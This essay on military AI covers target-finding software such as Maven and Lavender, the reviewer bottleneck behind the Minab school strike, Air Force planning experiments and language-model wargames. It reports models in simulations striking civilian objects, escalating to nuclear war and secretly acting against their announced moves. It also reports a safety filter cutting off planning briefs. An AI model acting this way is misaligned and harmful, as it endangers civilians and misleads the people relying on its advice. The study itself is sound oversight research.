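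The main benefit of an officer's independent judgement may be to reveal disagreement with the machine. Suppose the machine is right 90 per cent of the time, the officer is right 80 per cent of the time, and their errors are unrelated. With two possible answers, they will disagree in 26 cases out of 100, and the machine will be right in 18 of those. If the officer has no other information, she should follow the machine, and her own judgement will not have improved the decision. But if she can use a second sensor to settle nine out of ten disagreements correctly, the error rate falls from 10 per cent to about 5. This works only if the officer and the machine use different evidence, because they will probably agree if both rely on the same false radar track.

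## AI that finds targets, and the time left to check them

An officer can use independent evidence to correct a machine only if she has time to examine that evidence. Software that finds targets can reduce that time by giving the same reviewers more proposals to check. The best-documented example is the Maven Smart System, which the US military used in its 2026 war with Iran. On the first day of that war, American missiles hit a school in Minab, and investigators have since examined what part Maven played.

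The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 to apply AI to targeting and logistics. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Katrina Manson, a reporter who wrote a book about the project, says the Marine colonel who ran its daily work wanted to deliver intelligence straight to the people conducting operations. The project led to the Maven Smart System, developed by the software company Palantir. A Pentagon official said the system has more than 100,000 users, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data. Giving everyone the same information prevents confusion, but it probably also leaves fewer separate systems in which a second officer might find a different answer.

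### From sensor to assessment

A targeting chain, or "kill chain", is the series of steps from a sensor's first signal to a report on what the weapon did. Maven is used in most of them. It combines more than 150 data inputs, according to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, which summarises an investigation by Bloomberg. Computer vision, software that recognises objects in images, marks possible targets. Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic, then helps planners sort the information and set priorities, as Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) explains. US officials also credit Maven with helping to choose weapons, according to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026).

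| Step | What happens | Maven's reported part |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor data | Satellites, drones and other sources deliver images and signals | Combines the feeds |
| Detection | Someone or something notices an object, such as a possible missile launcher | Marks objects in images |
| Nomination | A planner proposes the object as a target | Suggests candidates and helps rank them |
| Vetting | Analysts check what the object is and whether the intelligence is current | Presents the intelligence; since Minab, also flags inconsistencies |
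| Legal review | A lawyer judges whether a strike would be lawful | No reported part in the judgement itself |
| Approval | A commander accepts or refuses the strike | Presents the case, but officials say it does not decide |
| Strike | A crew launches the weapon | Helps planners match weapons to targets beforehand |
| Assessment | Analysts work out what the weapon hit and whom it harmed | Little public information |

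The order varies in practice, and some forces add further checks. According to *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026), in British doctrine a legal adviser considers whether the force could lawfully strike and a policy adviser considers whether it should. A lawful strike may still turn a local community against the force, or anger a third country whose support a peace settlement would need.

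The number of objects normally shrinks at each step from detection to strike. In one day's images, software might detect 10,000 vehicles, and planners might nominate 200 of them. Vetting and legal review might leave 120, the commander might approve 80, and aircraft might manage to strike 60. A newspaper could call any of these figures the number of "targets", even though a mistake is far more serious at the last step, where it can kill a family, than at the first, where it wastes a few seconds of an analyst's time.

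### What the reported output measures

Maven could "process" about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterwards, according to Manson in GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (May 2026). "Process" could mean detecting objects, nominating them as targets or preparing complete proposals for a commander, but it does not mean striking them.

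The best-known staffing figure comes from a 2024 report by Emelia Probasco, which Kahn and colleagues cite. With Maven, about 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps performed comparably to a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 support staff in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Kahn and colleagues give no error rate for either group, so the comparison does not show whether 20 people can check proposed targets as well as they can produce them.

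Most of the figures for the war with Iran are counts of strikes. The United States and Israel hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, according to O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. These totals are approximate. Manson, speaking some days after the one-month mark, thought US Central Command, which ran the American campaign, had claimed about 12,000. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* also gives a figure of roughly 1,000 for the first day, but for targets the software suggested. The two numbers could match only if the coalition struck nearly every suggested target.

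Thirteen thousand strikes in a month is an average of about 430 a day, less than a tenth of the 5,000 that Maven can reportedly process. The first day's total also doesn't show how long reviewers had to check each target. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, which draws on The Washington Post, reports that officials had been developing possible targets in Iran for several years and added hundreds in the weeks before the attack. Reviewers could therefore have spent hours checking a site that was hit in the first hour.

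Manson cautions that the pace of the strikes may not be due to AI. A large air force with a target list prepared in advance can hit many targets quickly without it. Central Command says AI has shortened some processes from hours or days to as little as seconds, so AI probably helped, but it is unknown how much.

### Fourteen minutes or three

Suppose preparing a target nomination takes two hours and checking it takes 15 minutes. The check accounts for 11 per cent of the total time. If software cuts the preparation to two minutes, the same 15-minute check accounts for 88 per cent. The check is now the bottleneck, and a commander who wants to move even faster has little else to shorten.

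To estimate how more nominations would affect reviewers, suppose that 20 of them each work a 12-hour shift without breaks, for a total of 14,400 minutes a day. Suppose also that each nomination needs only one reviewer and that 2 per cent of nominations are wrong.

| Nominations a day | Minutes for each | Wrong nominations | Errors that pass if reviewers catch 70% | Errors that pass if reviewers catch 40% |
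|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 14.4 | 20 | 6 | 12 |
| 5,000 | 2.9 | 100 | 30 | 60 |

The staffing, the 2 per cent figure and both catch rates are assumptions, not measurements of Maven. If reviewers stay equally thorough, they miss five times as many errors when there are five times as many nominations. If shorter checks lower the catch rate from 70 to 40 per cent, missed errors rise tenfold, from 6 to 60. A lower catch rate seems more realistic, because people who are short of time tend to switch to quicker and often cruder methods.

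Hiring more reviewers would solve only part of the problem. A hundred reviewers would have 14.4 minutes for each of the 5,000 nominations, but if they caught 70 per cent of the errors, 30 would still get through. They would have to catch 94 per cent to keep the number of missed errors at six.

However, commanders don't have to approve more strikes when the software nominates more targets. If they want about 430 strikes a day and send only that many nominations to the reviewers, each check can take 33 minutes. At the same error and catch rates, two or three errors a day would get past the reviewers. Faster software would then give people more time for each decision, although it would also have largely determined which 430 nominations they saw. The danger arises when a commander treats the number of nominations as the number of targets the force should hit.

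She could instead limit the list to what her staff can check. If a proper check takes 15 minutes, the 20 reviewers can check 960 nominations a day, and any beyond that should wait.

Manson's account of an army artillery targeter suggests how a check can become a formality. He was sceptical of the software at first, but came round to it and found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets appeared, with little idea why the machine had chosen them. A reviewer who accepts every suggestion catches none of the machine's errors. This is one person's experience, and most of the suggestions may have been correct, but he had no way to tell by reviewing them this way.

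### The school in Minab

Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school on 28 February 2026. Drop Site News counted at least 156 deaths, 120 of them children, and its reporter describes the investigation in WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026). Iranian state media gave a total of 182, according to Egypt Independent.

The school stood on land that had belonged to a naval unit of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC). By 2017, walls and separate entrances divided it from the remaining base. A commercial satellite image from 2018 showed brightly painted walls and a football pitch. In 2019 an American intelligence analyst recorded the changes, but in a system that was not connected to the main database that targeting staff used. That database still listed the site as an IRGC facility in 2026. Analysts had looked at the building again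 since 2019 without correcting the entry, according to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*.

Officials told Bloomberg that the old classification went into Maven along with those of other possible targets, and that Maven included the school in its recommended targets for the first day. NDTV also mentions a New York Times report that targeting staff used seven-year-old satellite imagery that did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the commercial image from 2018, which shows the football pitch. Perhaps the military's imagery was older or less clear than the report implies.

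People could still have caught the error during vetting. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images for the US government, can compare old pictures with new ones, but Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported that it was unclear whether anyone had asked it to. Without that comparison, a reviewer had little reason to doubt the database.

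The Pentagon had also cut its staff for preventing civilian harm by about 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people. Central Command's team went from ten people to one. No such specialist reviewed the Minab site, and the rules did not require such a review. The government's order for an overwhelming first assault also shortened the time for finalising targets. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that haste is harder to excuse with pre-planned targets than with those found during a fight. The United States chose when this war would start, so it could have taken longer to check its targets.

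### What the investigations have established

NPR confirmed that a preliminary Pentagon inquiry had found the United States responsible for the strike on the school. An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been struck. Investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April, but an official told Egypt Independent that the failures went back years and needed further study. In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that advisers to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth were holding back the findings until at least 3 November. On 26 November, O'Connor wrote that the Pentagon had still not released them.

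A UN-backed fact-finding mission published its conclusions in September. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. This finding concerns what the attacker failed to verify and leaves open what the software did.

Public knowledge of AI's part therefore comes largely from officials who spoke anonymously. Bloomberg interviewed more than two dozen current and former officials, but many later articles repeat its investigation without adding independent support. Officials may also have reason to blame a machine, a rival office or an earlier government.

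Their accounts agree that the mistake began with people. Someone classified the site as military when it was military, and nobody updated the main record. Zee News reports no evidence that Maven malfunctioned, and The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that the available reporting does not show an AI system deciding on its own to attack a school. According to The New York Times (2026), Claude does not directly create targets, but it works with Maven to identify points of interest. David Petraeus, a retired general and former head of the CIA, said in NDTV's *'Human Pulled The Trigger, Machine Helped'* that he believes a human made the decision with AI's help. He did not claim to have seen the investigation.

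The software may still have contributed to the accident, even if it worked as designed. Officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Why they expected this is unclear. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that no evidence showed its software to be at fault. Both statements could be true. The contract may have made the government responsible for checking the data while the staff thought the software was doing it, in which case nobody was checking.

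Relying on the absence of a warning is the kind of automation bias that the West Point aircraft task could not detect. Maven put a human mistake into a ranked list, whereas Patriot made the original error itself in 2003.

People still dispute whether the school would have survived without Maven. A planner working by hand from the same database might well have nominated the site too. A slower process would have helped only if someone had used the extra time to order a new photograph or ask the local experts.

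Suppose that half of the 100 wrong nominations in the earlier calculation are mistakes in reading an image and half come from outdated records. Reviewers catch 70 per cent of the first kind but only 10 per cent of the second, because they consult the same records, so 60 errors pass. If more time let them catch 90 per cent of the image mistakes, 50 errors would pass, compared with 30 if fresh images instead let them catch 70 per cent of the errors from outdated records. These percentages are invented, but Minab seems to be an error of the second kind, where looking longer at the same screen helps little.

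### Lavender in Gaza

The dispute over Israel's Lavender system is about both what the system produces and how long officers spend checking it. In April 2024 the magazine +972 and its partner Local Call reported the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza. By these accounts, Lavender used AI to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a strike, although an internal check had found the system wrong in about 10 per cent of cases.

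The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed lawful targets. It said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently.

The military says that an entry in Lavender comes before nomination and that the real check comes later. The officers say that the entry was already close to a nomination and that the later check was very short. Twenty officers could check 37,000 names in about ten hours at 20 seconds each, but would need 39 shifts of 12 hours at 15 minutes each. Records of how long analysts worked on each name could settle much of the dispute, but the public has not seen them.

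Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of checks lasting only seconds were probably wrong. Citing later reporting by Elizabeth Dwoskin, they attribute the way Israel used Lavender to the level of confidence its commanders would accept. They say this only in a footnote to a study of something else, so it carries limited weight, and it does not contradict the officers' other claims.

If a system gives each person a score, a human has to choose the score above which analysts treat someone as a suspect. Suppose 1,000 people score above 90, of whom 50 are civilians, and another 4,000 score between 70 and 90, of whom 800 are civilians. Lowering the threshold from 90 to 70 multiplies the list by five and the number of civilians on it by 17, without any change to the software. Every later reviewer then works from the longer list. A commander who sets the threshold is making a decision about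 thousands of people at once, even if other officers approve each strike separately.

The 37,000 figure also counts people the system marked, whether or not the military attacked them. Applying the 10 per cent error rate to the whole list would give 3,700 wrongly marked people. This is not an estimate of deaths, because some people on the list may never have been attacked, and strikes on others killed relatives and neighbours who were not on it.

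### Whether approval is still a decision

Defenders of these systems stress that people keep the authority to decide. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said that AI helps staff go through large amounts of information quickly, while humans decide what to attack and when. The Georgia Tech article, by a scholar who served as a naval intelligence officer, likewise classes Maven, Claude and Lavender as decision support, not weapons. He argues that such systems are only as good as the organisations that use them. Better sensors and faster weapons, he notes, add to the information a force has to process, and an army that refused AI would still have to process it.

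Better use of data might also spare civilians. The pitch and the painted walls in Minab were visible from space, and software can compare thousands of sites with recent images far faster than analysts can. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries don't get features that prevent such harm because they rarely ask for them.

Since Minab, Central Command has asked for changes to Maven. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, another summary of Bloomberg's reporting, describes dozens of them. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in civilian use. The military has also added more public information to the process and tightened its rules for updating information on planned targets before a strike. These features were added within months, which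 suggests that they were feasible before the war.

Critics answer that formal authority means little if the person has no time to use it. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review the intelligence and that mistakes will follow, but he gives no figure for the window. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses made a similar case to Congress in September. Summers, who is concerned with the legitimacy of Western armed forces, argues that they cannot keep their present form of oversight while targeting at machine speed. He wants allied governments to redesign that oversight and agree now which judgements should stay with people.

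The critics have the better argument wherever there are more nominations than reviewers can check, because formal authority doesn't give reviewers more time. The defenders are right that this imbalance is a choice. By July, Cooper had reportedly told the White House that the target list for the Iran campaign was mostly exhausted, and the war continued. Staff could probably have spent some of the hours saved in February on checking without setting the campaign back much.

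The new warnings in Maven could relieve the pressure on reviewers, but they could also lead reviewers to skip nominations that have no warning. Suppose the software flags 1,500 of 5,000 nominations. If the 20 reviewers examine only those, they have 9.6 minutes for each instead of 2.9. The other 3,500 then pass without a human check, and staff will naturally take the absence of a flag to mean that the intelligence is sound. Staff at Central Command made the same assumption before Minab. That assumption is safer now that the software looks for such problems, but only to the extent that it finds them. Maven also can't correct the military's main database, so unless a person changes the entry, the same site may return on the next list.

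Nobody outside the military can say how often the flags are right or how many errors reviewers catch. Lewis thinks the greatest risk is that nobody checks the results of a strike afterwards, whether a person or an AI made the decision. Such checks could supply real error and catch rates to replace those assumed in the calculation above, but they require analysts from the same small pool as the people who vet the next day's targets.

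## AI that writes plans and gives strategic advice

Maven mostly helps staff find and rank targets. Other software proposes what a whole force should do next, and researchers have had language models play national leaders in simulated nuclear crises. A plan is harder to check than a single target because its parts depend on one another and its worst fault may be an omission.

### How software produces a course of action

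Planning software needs much the same information as a human staff: the mission, the forces available, the terrain, and constraints such as fuel limits and rules of engagement. It returns one or more courses of action, which set out who does what, where and when, and often include a score or a short justification.

A program can produce plans by search. It combines the available forces in as many ways as it has time for, discards combinations that break a rule and scores the rest. Suppose a commander has 12 aircraft, and each could carry one of five weapons, fly one of four routes and leave at one of six times. She has 1,440 ways to send one aircraft and about 950,000 ways to send two. A computer can check them all, while a staff has to guess which few are worth examining. But if nobody included cloud cover in the rules, the program will score every plan as if the sky were clear.

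A language model learns from a large body of text to predict what comes next. It writes a plan as it would any other text, based on the mission and any documents it receives. An early example is COA-GPT, which the US Army researchers Vinicius Goecks and Nicholas Waytowich published in 2024. According to *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs* (2025), the commander enters the mission as text or an image, and the system supplies the model with military doctrine and returns courses of action within seconds. Such a model can work from a loosely worded order that a search program could not use. It can also write a fluent plan that sends tanks over a bridge too weak to carry them, unless something makes it check the load.

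Developers can combine a language model with a separate program that checks its plans. In *IFPV* (2026), several language-model agents turn a commander's intent into a sequence of actions, and a second program plays it out against a simulated opponent. Compared with a language model that planned in a single step, the system improved mission success by 19.4 per cent and cut the average cost of an operation by 41.7 per cent. However, single-step planning is an easy standard to beat, and the paper does not compare the system with human planners. The result also depends on how well the simulated opponent represents a real one.

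### The DASH experiments

The US Air Force has compared plans from people and machines in a series of experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), which began in Las Vegas in April 2025. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* explains that the service divides command and control into 52 choices, and that each sprint addresses one. In the second and third sprints, six companies and a team of military programmers built the AI tools. Air battle managers, who direct aircraft and assign them to tasks, tried the second sprint's tools in simulated operations and told the developers what to change.

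| | DASH 2, July 2025 | DASH 3, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Choose the best weapon system for each target | Write courses of action for varied problems, such as rerouting aircraft from a damaged base |
| People without AI | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | About 19 minutes; 48% of plans viable |
| Software | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | Under a minute |
| Quality of the software's plans | Error rates similar to people's | 97% viable for the best tool |

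The size of the speed advantage depends on what is measured. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), Major General Robert Claude, a member of the project team, gave the times for the second sprint. By his figures, the software took less than a hundredth of the time and produced plans at 400 times the rate. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the project, told DefenseScoop that recommendations came 16 times faster.

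Accounts of the plans' quality also differ. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* reports that the software's accuracy was "on par with human performance". The general said some of its plans were not completely viable. Both can be true, since people make mistakes too. His example, in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, was a plan that relied on an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. A battle manager has to know the weapon to catch this mistake, which is less obvious than sending tanks to attack a ship at sea.

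Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. Reading them all in that hour would leave 0.6 seconds for each. In practice, a battle manager looks at the top of a ranked list. One company's recommendations were about 70 per cent valid. At that rate, about 90 of the 300 would be faulty. The harm would depend on how many of those ranked near the top, but Ohlund gave only the overall rate.

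Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that, in the third sprint, 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were "viable and tactically valid", compared with 48 per cent of those by American, Canadian and British personnel. Henley writes for an Air Force public affairs office, so this is the service's own account.

Ohlund added several caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers chose problems outside the participants' usual training, such as protecting a disabled Navy vessel, and put them under time pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of background, much of which people forgot or misremembered under stress. The developers of the best tool had reformatted every spreadsheet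 and translated the written material for their software. In a war, someone would have to do this with data that kept changing.

The comparison also favours the machines because it sets the best of several tools against people's typical performance. The simulation could not fully represent weather, so staff announced effects such as a closed airfield manually. The 97 per cent figure therefore doesn't show that the tools had learned to allow for cloud.

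Neither Henley nor Ohlund explains who judged the plans or by what standard. Judges who know which plans came from a machine may score them differently. A standard based on fuel, range and timing would favour software, which is good at calculating these. A plan can also be viable and still fail to serve its purpose, like the river-crossing timetable that left out the ridge. The result would be more convincing if officers from outside the project had scored the plans against published criteria without knowing who or what had written them.

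Generating courses of action is just one of 13 steps in the Air Force's framework for developing an executable plan. If software performed each of the 13 steps correctly 97 per cent of the time, and its errors were independent and uncorrected, about 67 per cent of the plans would be free of error. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use.

In May 2026 the Air Force linked three steps in a larger experiment called MASH, using AI tools to recommend what could be done about a target, rank the means of doing it and add supporting forces. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) quotes a captain whose team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task and completed five or six with the tool. The participants also acted as "expert evaluators" while working beside the developers to improve the tools. Ohlund told DefenseScoop, in *Air Force, Space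 Force combine multiple AI tools*, that the data analysis was still under way, and described only "initial trends".

In the latest sprint, the rules of engagement changed during the simulation. Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that Ohlund wants participants to face problems with "no perfect answer". Such problems should test judgement better, but they make viability harder to score. Henley gives no figures for speed or quality.

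### Defining the problem

In the DASH experiments, someone else had already defined the problem. A staff usually has to do this itself, in a step called mission analysis, by working out which tasks the mission requires, what limits apply, which reports it can rely on and what the commander still needs to know. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 language models, including several of the most capable current ones, on this step.

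Planning experts wrote ten fictional crises, each with ten to twelve documents such as orders, intelligence summaries and legal annexes. Some reports were unconfirmed and some figures contradicted one another. In the main test, each model wrote several briefs of up to 3,000 words per crisis. The experts also wrote 1,257 checklist items. Most were points a good brief should contain, and the rest were specific mistakes it should avoid. Another language model, GPT-5.6, marked the briefs against these items.

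The best model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, got 62 per cent of the items right. The models' success depended heavily on how much they had to infer.

| What the brief had to contain | Average share the models got right |
|---|---|
| Facts stated in a single document | 58% |
| Conclusions drawn from several facts | 49% |
| Judgements that no document stated | 33% |
| *By planning step:* limits on what the force may do | 72% |
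| *By planning step:* decisions the commander will face, and places to watch | 38% |
| *By planning step:* information the commander still needs | 31% |

Of the points the briefs missed, about 60% were absent altogether, and fewer than 2% failed because the content was wrong or unsupported. In one crisis, about the killing of civilians in Cuba, a table named seven partner governments. Claude Opus 5 cited that table three times, but its brief mentioned only "willing regional partners". The brief also listed the Cuban regime's weaknesses without explaining how protecting civilians would exploit them. Neither passage contains a false statement for a reviewer to correct.

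The briefs did contain about four other mistakes each, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact. Giving the models more computation for reasoning changed their scores by at most 0.08, on a scale where a perfect brief scores 1, and sometimes lowered them.

The benchmark can't show whether a staff would do better, because no people wrote briefs for it. A human brief takes a planning team a week or more. The length limit also lowered the models' scores somewhat, since GPT-6 Astra's score rose by 0.078 without it. Planners also disagree about what a brief has achieved. When four of them graded the same 190 items, their agreement was only 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and they split evenly on 26 items. The drop from stated facts to inferred judgements is more reliable than the 62 per cent figure, because it appeared in every model.

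Three of the four authors work for Scale AI, which sells planning software to the US military. A benchmark on which every model has room to improve could help Scale AI's business, but the team has published the documents, briefs and marks for others to check. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) lists the company as a partner in Thunderforge, a project to draft and wargame plans for American commands in the Pacific and Europe. Drinkall also lists an extension of the Army's Vantage data platform, which supports planning, but only infers that it will use language models.

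### Language models in simulated crises

In early experiments, language models tended to make aggressive strategic decisions. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) summarises a 2024 study in which models played eight nations over 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions. All five models tested were prone to sudden escalation, in some cases to nuclear weapons. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) describes another 2024 study, in which Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with human national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and their choices depended heavily on how the scenario was framed.

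Later models raise the same concern. In October 2025, Drinkall published results from 90 simulated conflicts, set in three regions, in which GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 chose military actions. All three models attacked civilian objects in breach of the laws of war, at rates between 16.7 and 66.7 per cent. Llama chose an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian objects per simulation and Gemini 0.90, so an armed force's choice of model may affect how much harm civilians suffer. Drinkall's measure of how many civilian casualties the models would tolerate rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. These were general-purpose models, and Drinkall warns that the results do not predict how versions adapted for military use would behave.

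Payne's experiment used newer models and longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation occasionally replaced a choice with a more violent one to represent an accident.

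| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14%, both by accident |
| Games won without a deadline | 100% | 25% | 0% |
| Games won with a deadline | 33% | 38% | 75% |

The percentages are based on few games. Gemini's 7 per cent represents one game, and GPT-5.2 played only four games against other models without a deadline. Still, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline, compared with 17 per cent of games without one. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so the scenarios may explain part of the difference.

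No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. The models did sometimes de-escalate by reducing their level of violence. But an adviser that never proposes a compromise would leave out an option that has ended real crises.

It is unclear how much of this applies to advice for a real government. The models played leaders in games that always produced a winner, and they had no population to lose. No people played the same games, so we cannot tell whether human players would have conceded more. The experiment is stronger evidence that a model's behaviour in one situation may not predict its behaviour in another.

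The models had the same difficulty with one another. In one game, GPT-5.2 showed restraint for most of 18 turns. Gemini cited this record in forecasting a conventional attack, but GPT-5.2 then immediately chose a large nuclear campaign. In another game, Gemini wrote that its opponent's "crying wolf" might hide a real strike, but still predicted only a threat.

Advice can also fail to change when it should. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, found that safety training made a language model less likely to reverse its recommendation when circumstances justified it. In Park's mathematical model, reversing a recommendation that a system gives 99 per cent of the time requires about three times as large a departure from its normal behaviour as reversing one it gives 90 per cent of the time. Park tested business decisions, so the effect may differ in military ones.

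A safety filter can also cut the advice off. In Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues' test, the filter on Claude Fable 5.1 stopped the model mid-sentence in every brief for one crisis and in four out of five for another. A staff that relied on the model would need another way to finish the brief.

### Which human limits the tools relax

The tools help commanders search for options. A staff sergeant in the second DASH sprint told DefenseScoop that when he needed to investigate something, he automatically thought of a reconnaissance aircraft, although a satellite might do the job without risking a crew. Experience helps commanders recognise a workable action quickly, but it tends to bring familiar actions to mind. Software can add options from outside an officer's own service.

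These systems also relax the limits of memory. Ohlund explained the third sprint by saying that "the computer does not forget". They also save staff hours of drafting, and the staff could use that time to examine the plan more closely, provided the commander does not give them more tasks.

People still have to choose the goal, because a planning program takes it as an input. In the Cuban crisis, the president had ordered an operation to protect civilians and also wanted separate plans for regime change. A program that merged the two might produce an excellent plan for an invasion nobody had approved. Someone has to notice the tension between the two aims and decide which one the force serves.

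Human planners also struggle against opponents who adapt, but software may make the problem worse by giving forecasts more precision than the evidence justifies. If a plan wins 90 per cent of simulated battles, that figure measures only its performance against the simulated enemy. A real enemy may learn what kind of plan the software favours and prepare for it.

Omissions are probably the greatest danger for a busy staff. An officer can check every line of a brief, but she can't find what is missing unless she knows what should be there. Suppose a good brief would make 100 points and the software's draft makes 60. If she only checks the draft, the other 40 stay missing. If she first writes her own list and independently thinks of half the points, her list and the draft together will cover about 80. The gain is smaller if people and software miss the same points. It may disappear if she lets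 the draft guide her list, or if years of reading drafts have left her out of practice at mission analysis.

### How a menu can fix the choice

Ohlund wants software to give commanders the "highest quality menu of decisions". Whoever writes the menu can make much of the choice before the commander sees it, as with the software that cut 400 supply routes to three. Suppose planning software has four plans for getting a brigade across a river. It scores each plan from 0 to 100 for speed and for safety, then shows the commander the two with the highest combined scores.

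| Plan | Speed | Safety | Total if speed counts for 70% | Total if speed counts for 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: cross at the landing tonight | 90 | 40 | **75** | 60 |
| B: cross at two places tonight | 80 | 45 | **70** | 59 |
| C: cross after a long bombardment | 50 | 75 | 58 | **65** |
| D: go round by the northern ford | 30 | 90 | 48 | **66** |

Bold totals mark the plans she sees. Under the first weighting, these are A and B. If she cares most about safety, she will pick B, although D is twice as safe. She may compare A and B carefully and never learn that the 70 per cent weighting, which a developer may have set months earlier, excluded the plan she would have preferred. A fifth option, asking the division for another day, may not appear under any weighting because it isn't a movement of forces.

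Finished plans may also be harder to reject than sketches. If each comes with a map, a timetable and draft orders, asking for something different seems like throwing away completed work. Most of Thunholm's participants decided early, and plans that arrive within seconds could shape an early decision before a commander has formed her own view of the problem. This is an inference, since the published DASH results include no test of it.

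Park draws on economic theory to distinguish formal authority from real authority, which tends to pass to whoever controls the information and proposes the options. A manager who only signs off on a system's proposals may keep only formal authority.

Human staffs have always influenced commanders' decisions through the options they present. An officer with three courses of action to present can pair a favourite with two weak alternatives. Ohlund compares the software's job to that of "any good staff officer", who packages the options for the general. Habits and rivalries within a staff also narrow what it proposes. Software could widen the choice, since it can record every plan it discards and rerun the search with different weights in seconds.

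This reply is largely right, but a commander knows her staff better than her software and can hear them argue. If many headquarters use the same program, they will also share its priorities and its gaps, whereas different staffs would make different mistakes. A commercial language model's priorities may not be written down anywhere. Park found that training shifted a model's priorities between groups of people instead of making it neutral, and that organisations using commercial models could not freely change such priorities by rewording their instructions.

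A commander can regain some control over the choice by setting the weights herself before she sees any plans. She can also ask for the best plan that does not cross at the landing tonight. In the example, that request would add C and D to the menu even if speed still counted for 70 per cent.

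## Tests and rules for which decisions can be handed over

A commander who chooses the weights and lets software score the plans hands over only part of the decision. Researchers have proposed several tests for which parts can go to a machine, but the tests give conflicting answers for some of the most dangerous parts. Governments have also written rules, mostly for weapons and much less for software that advises.

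### Good data and clear judgement

In *Prediction and Judgment*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) apply an economic argument to war. Machine learning has made statistical prediction easier, which raises the value of the good data and clear judgement that people need alongside it. Both may be lacking in war, so Goldfarb and Lindsay expect armies that rely more on AI to depend more on people.

According to Georgia Tech, they divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction means interpreting the data, for instance concluding that a vehicle is a missile launcher. Judgement means working out which action best serves one's goals and values, for instance deciding whether destroying the launcher is worth the risk to the house beside it.

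The two conditions produce four cases. If the data are good and the judgement is clear, software can decide. If the data are good but people disagree about what matters, software can predict and a person should choose. If both are poor, people should decide, though they may also get it wrong. The case most likely to mislead is clear judgement with poor data, because everyone knows what they want and the machine still produces an answer. *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022) similarly argues that automation generally helps when the information is good and the judgements are precise and fairly predictable.

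It is hard to know beforehand whether the data are good. The Patriot crews of 2003 had little reason to doubt theirs. In a chapter that Schraagen quotes, Lindsay goes further and calls AI "an economic product of peace", because war destroys the stable conditions it needs. That seems too strong for tasks governed by physics. A missile follows the same laws of motion in war as in a test, although an enemy can still jam the radar that tracks it.

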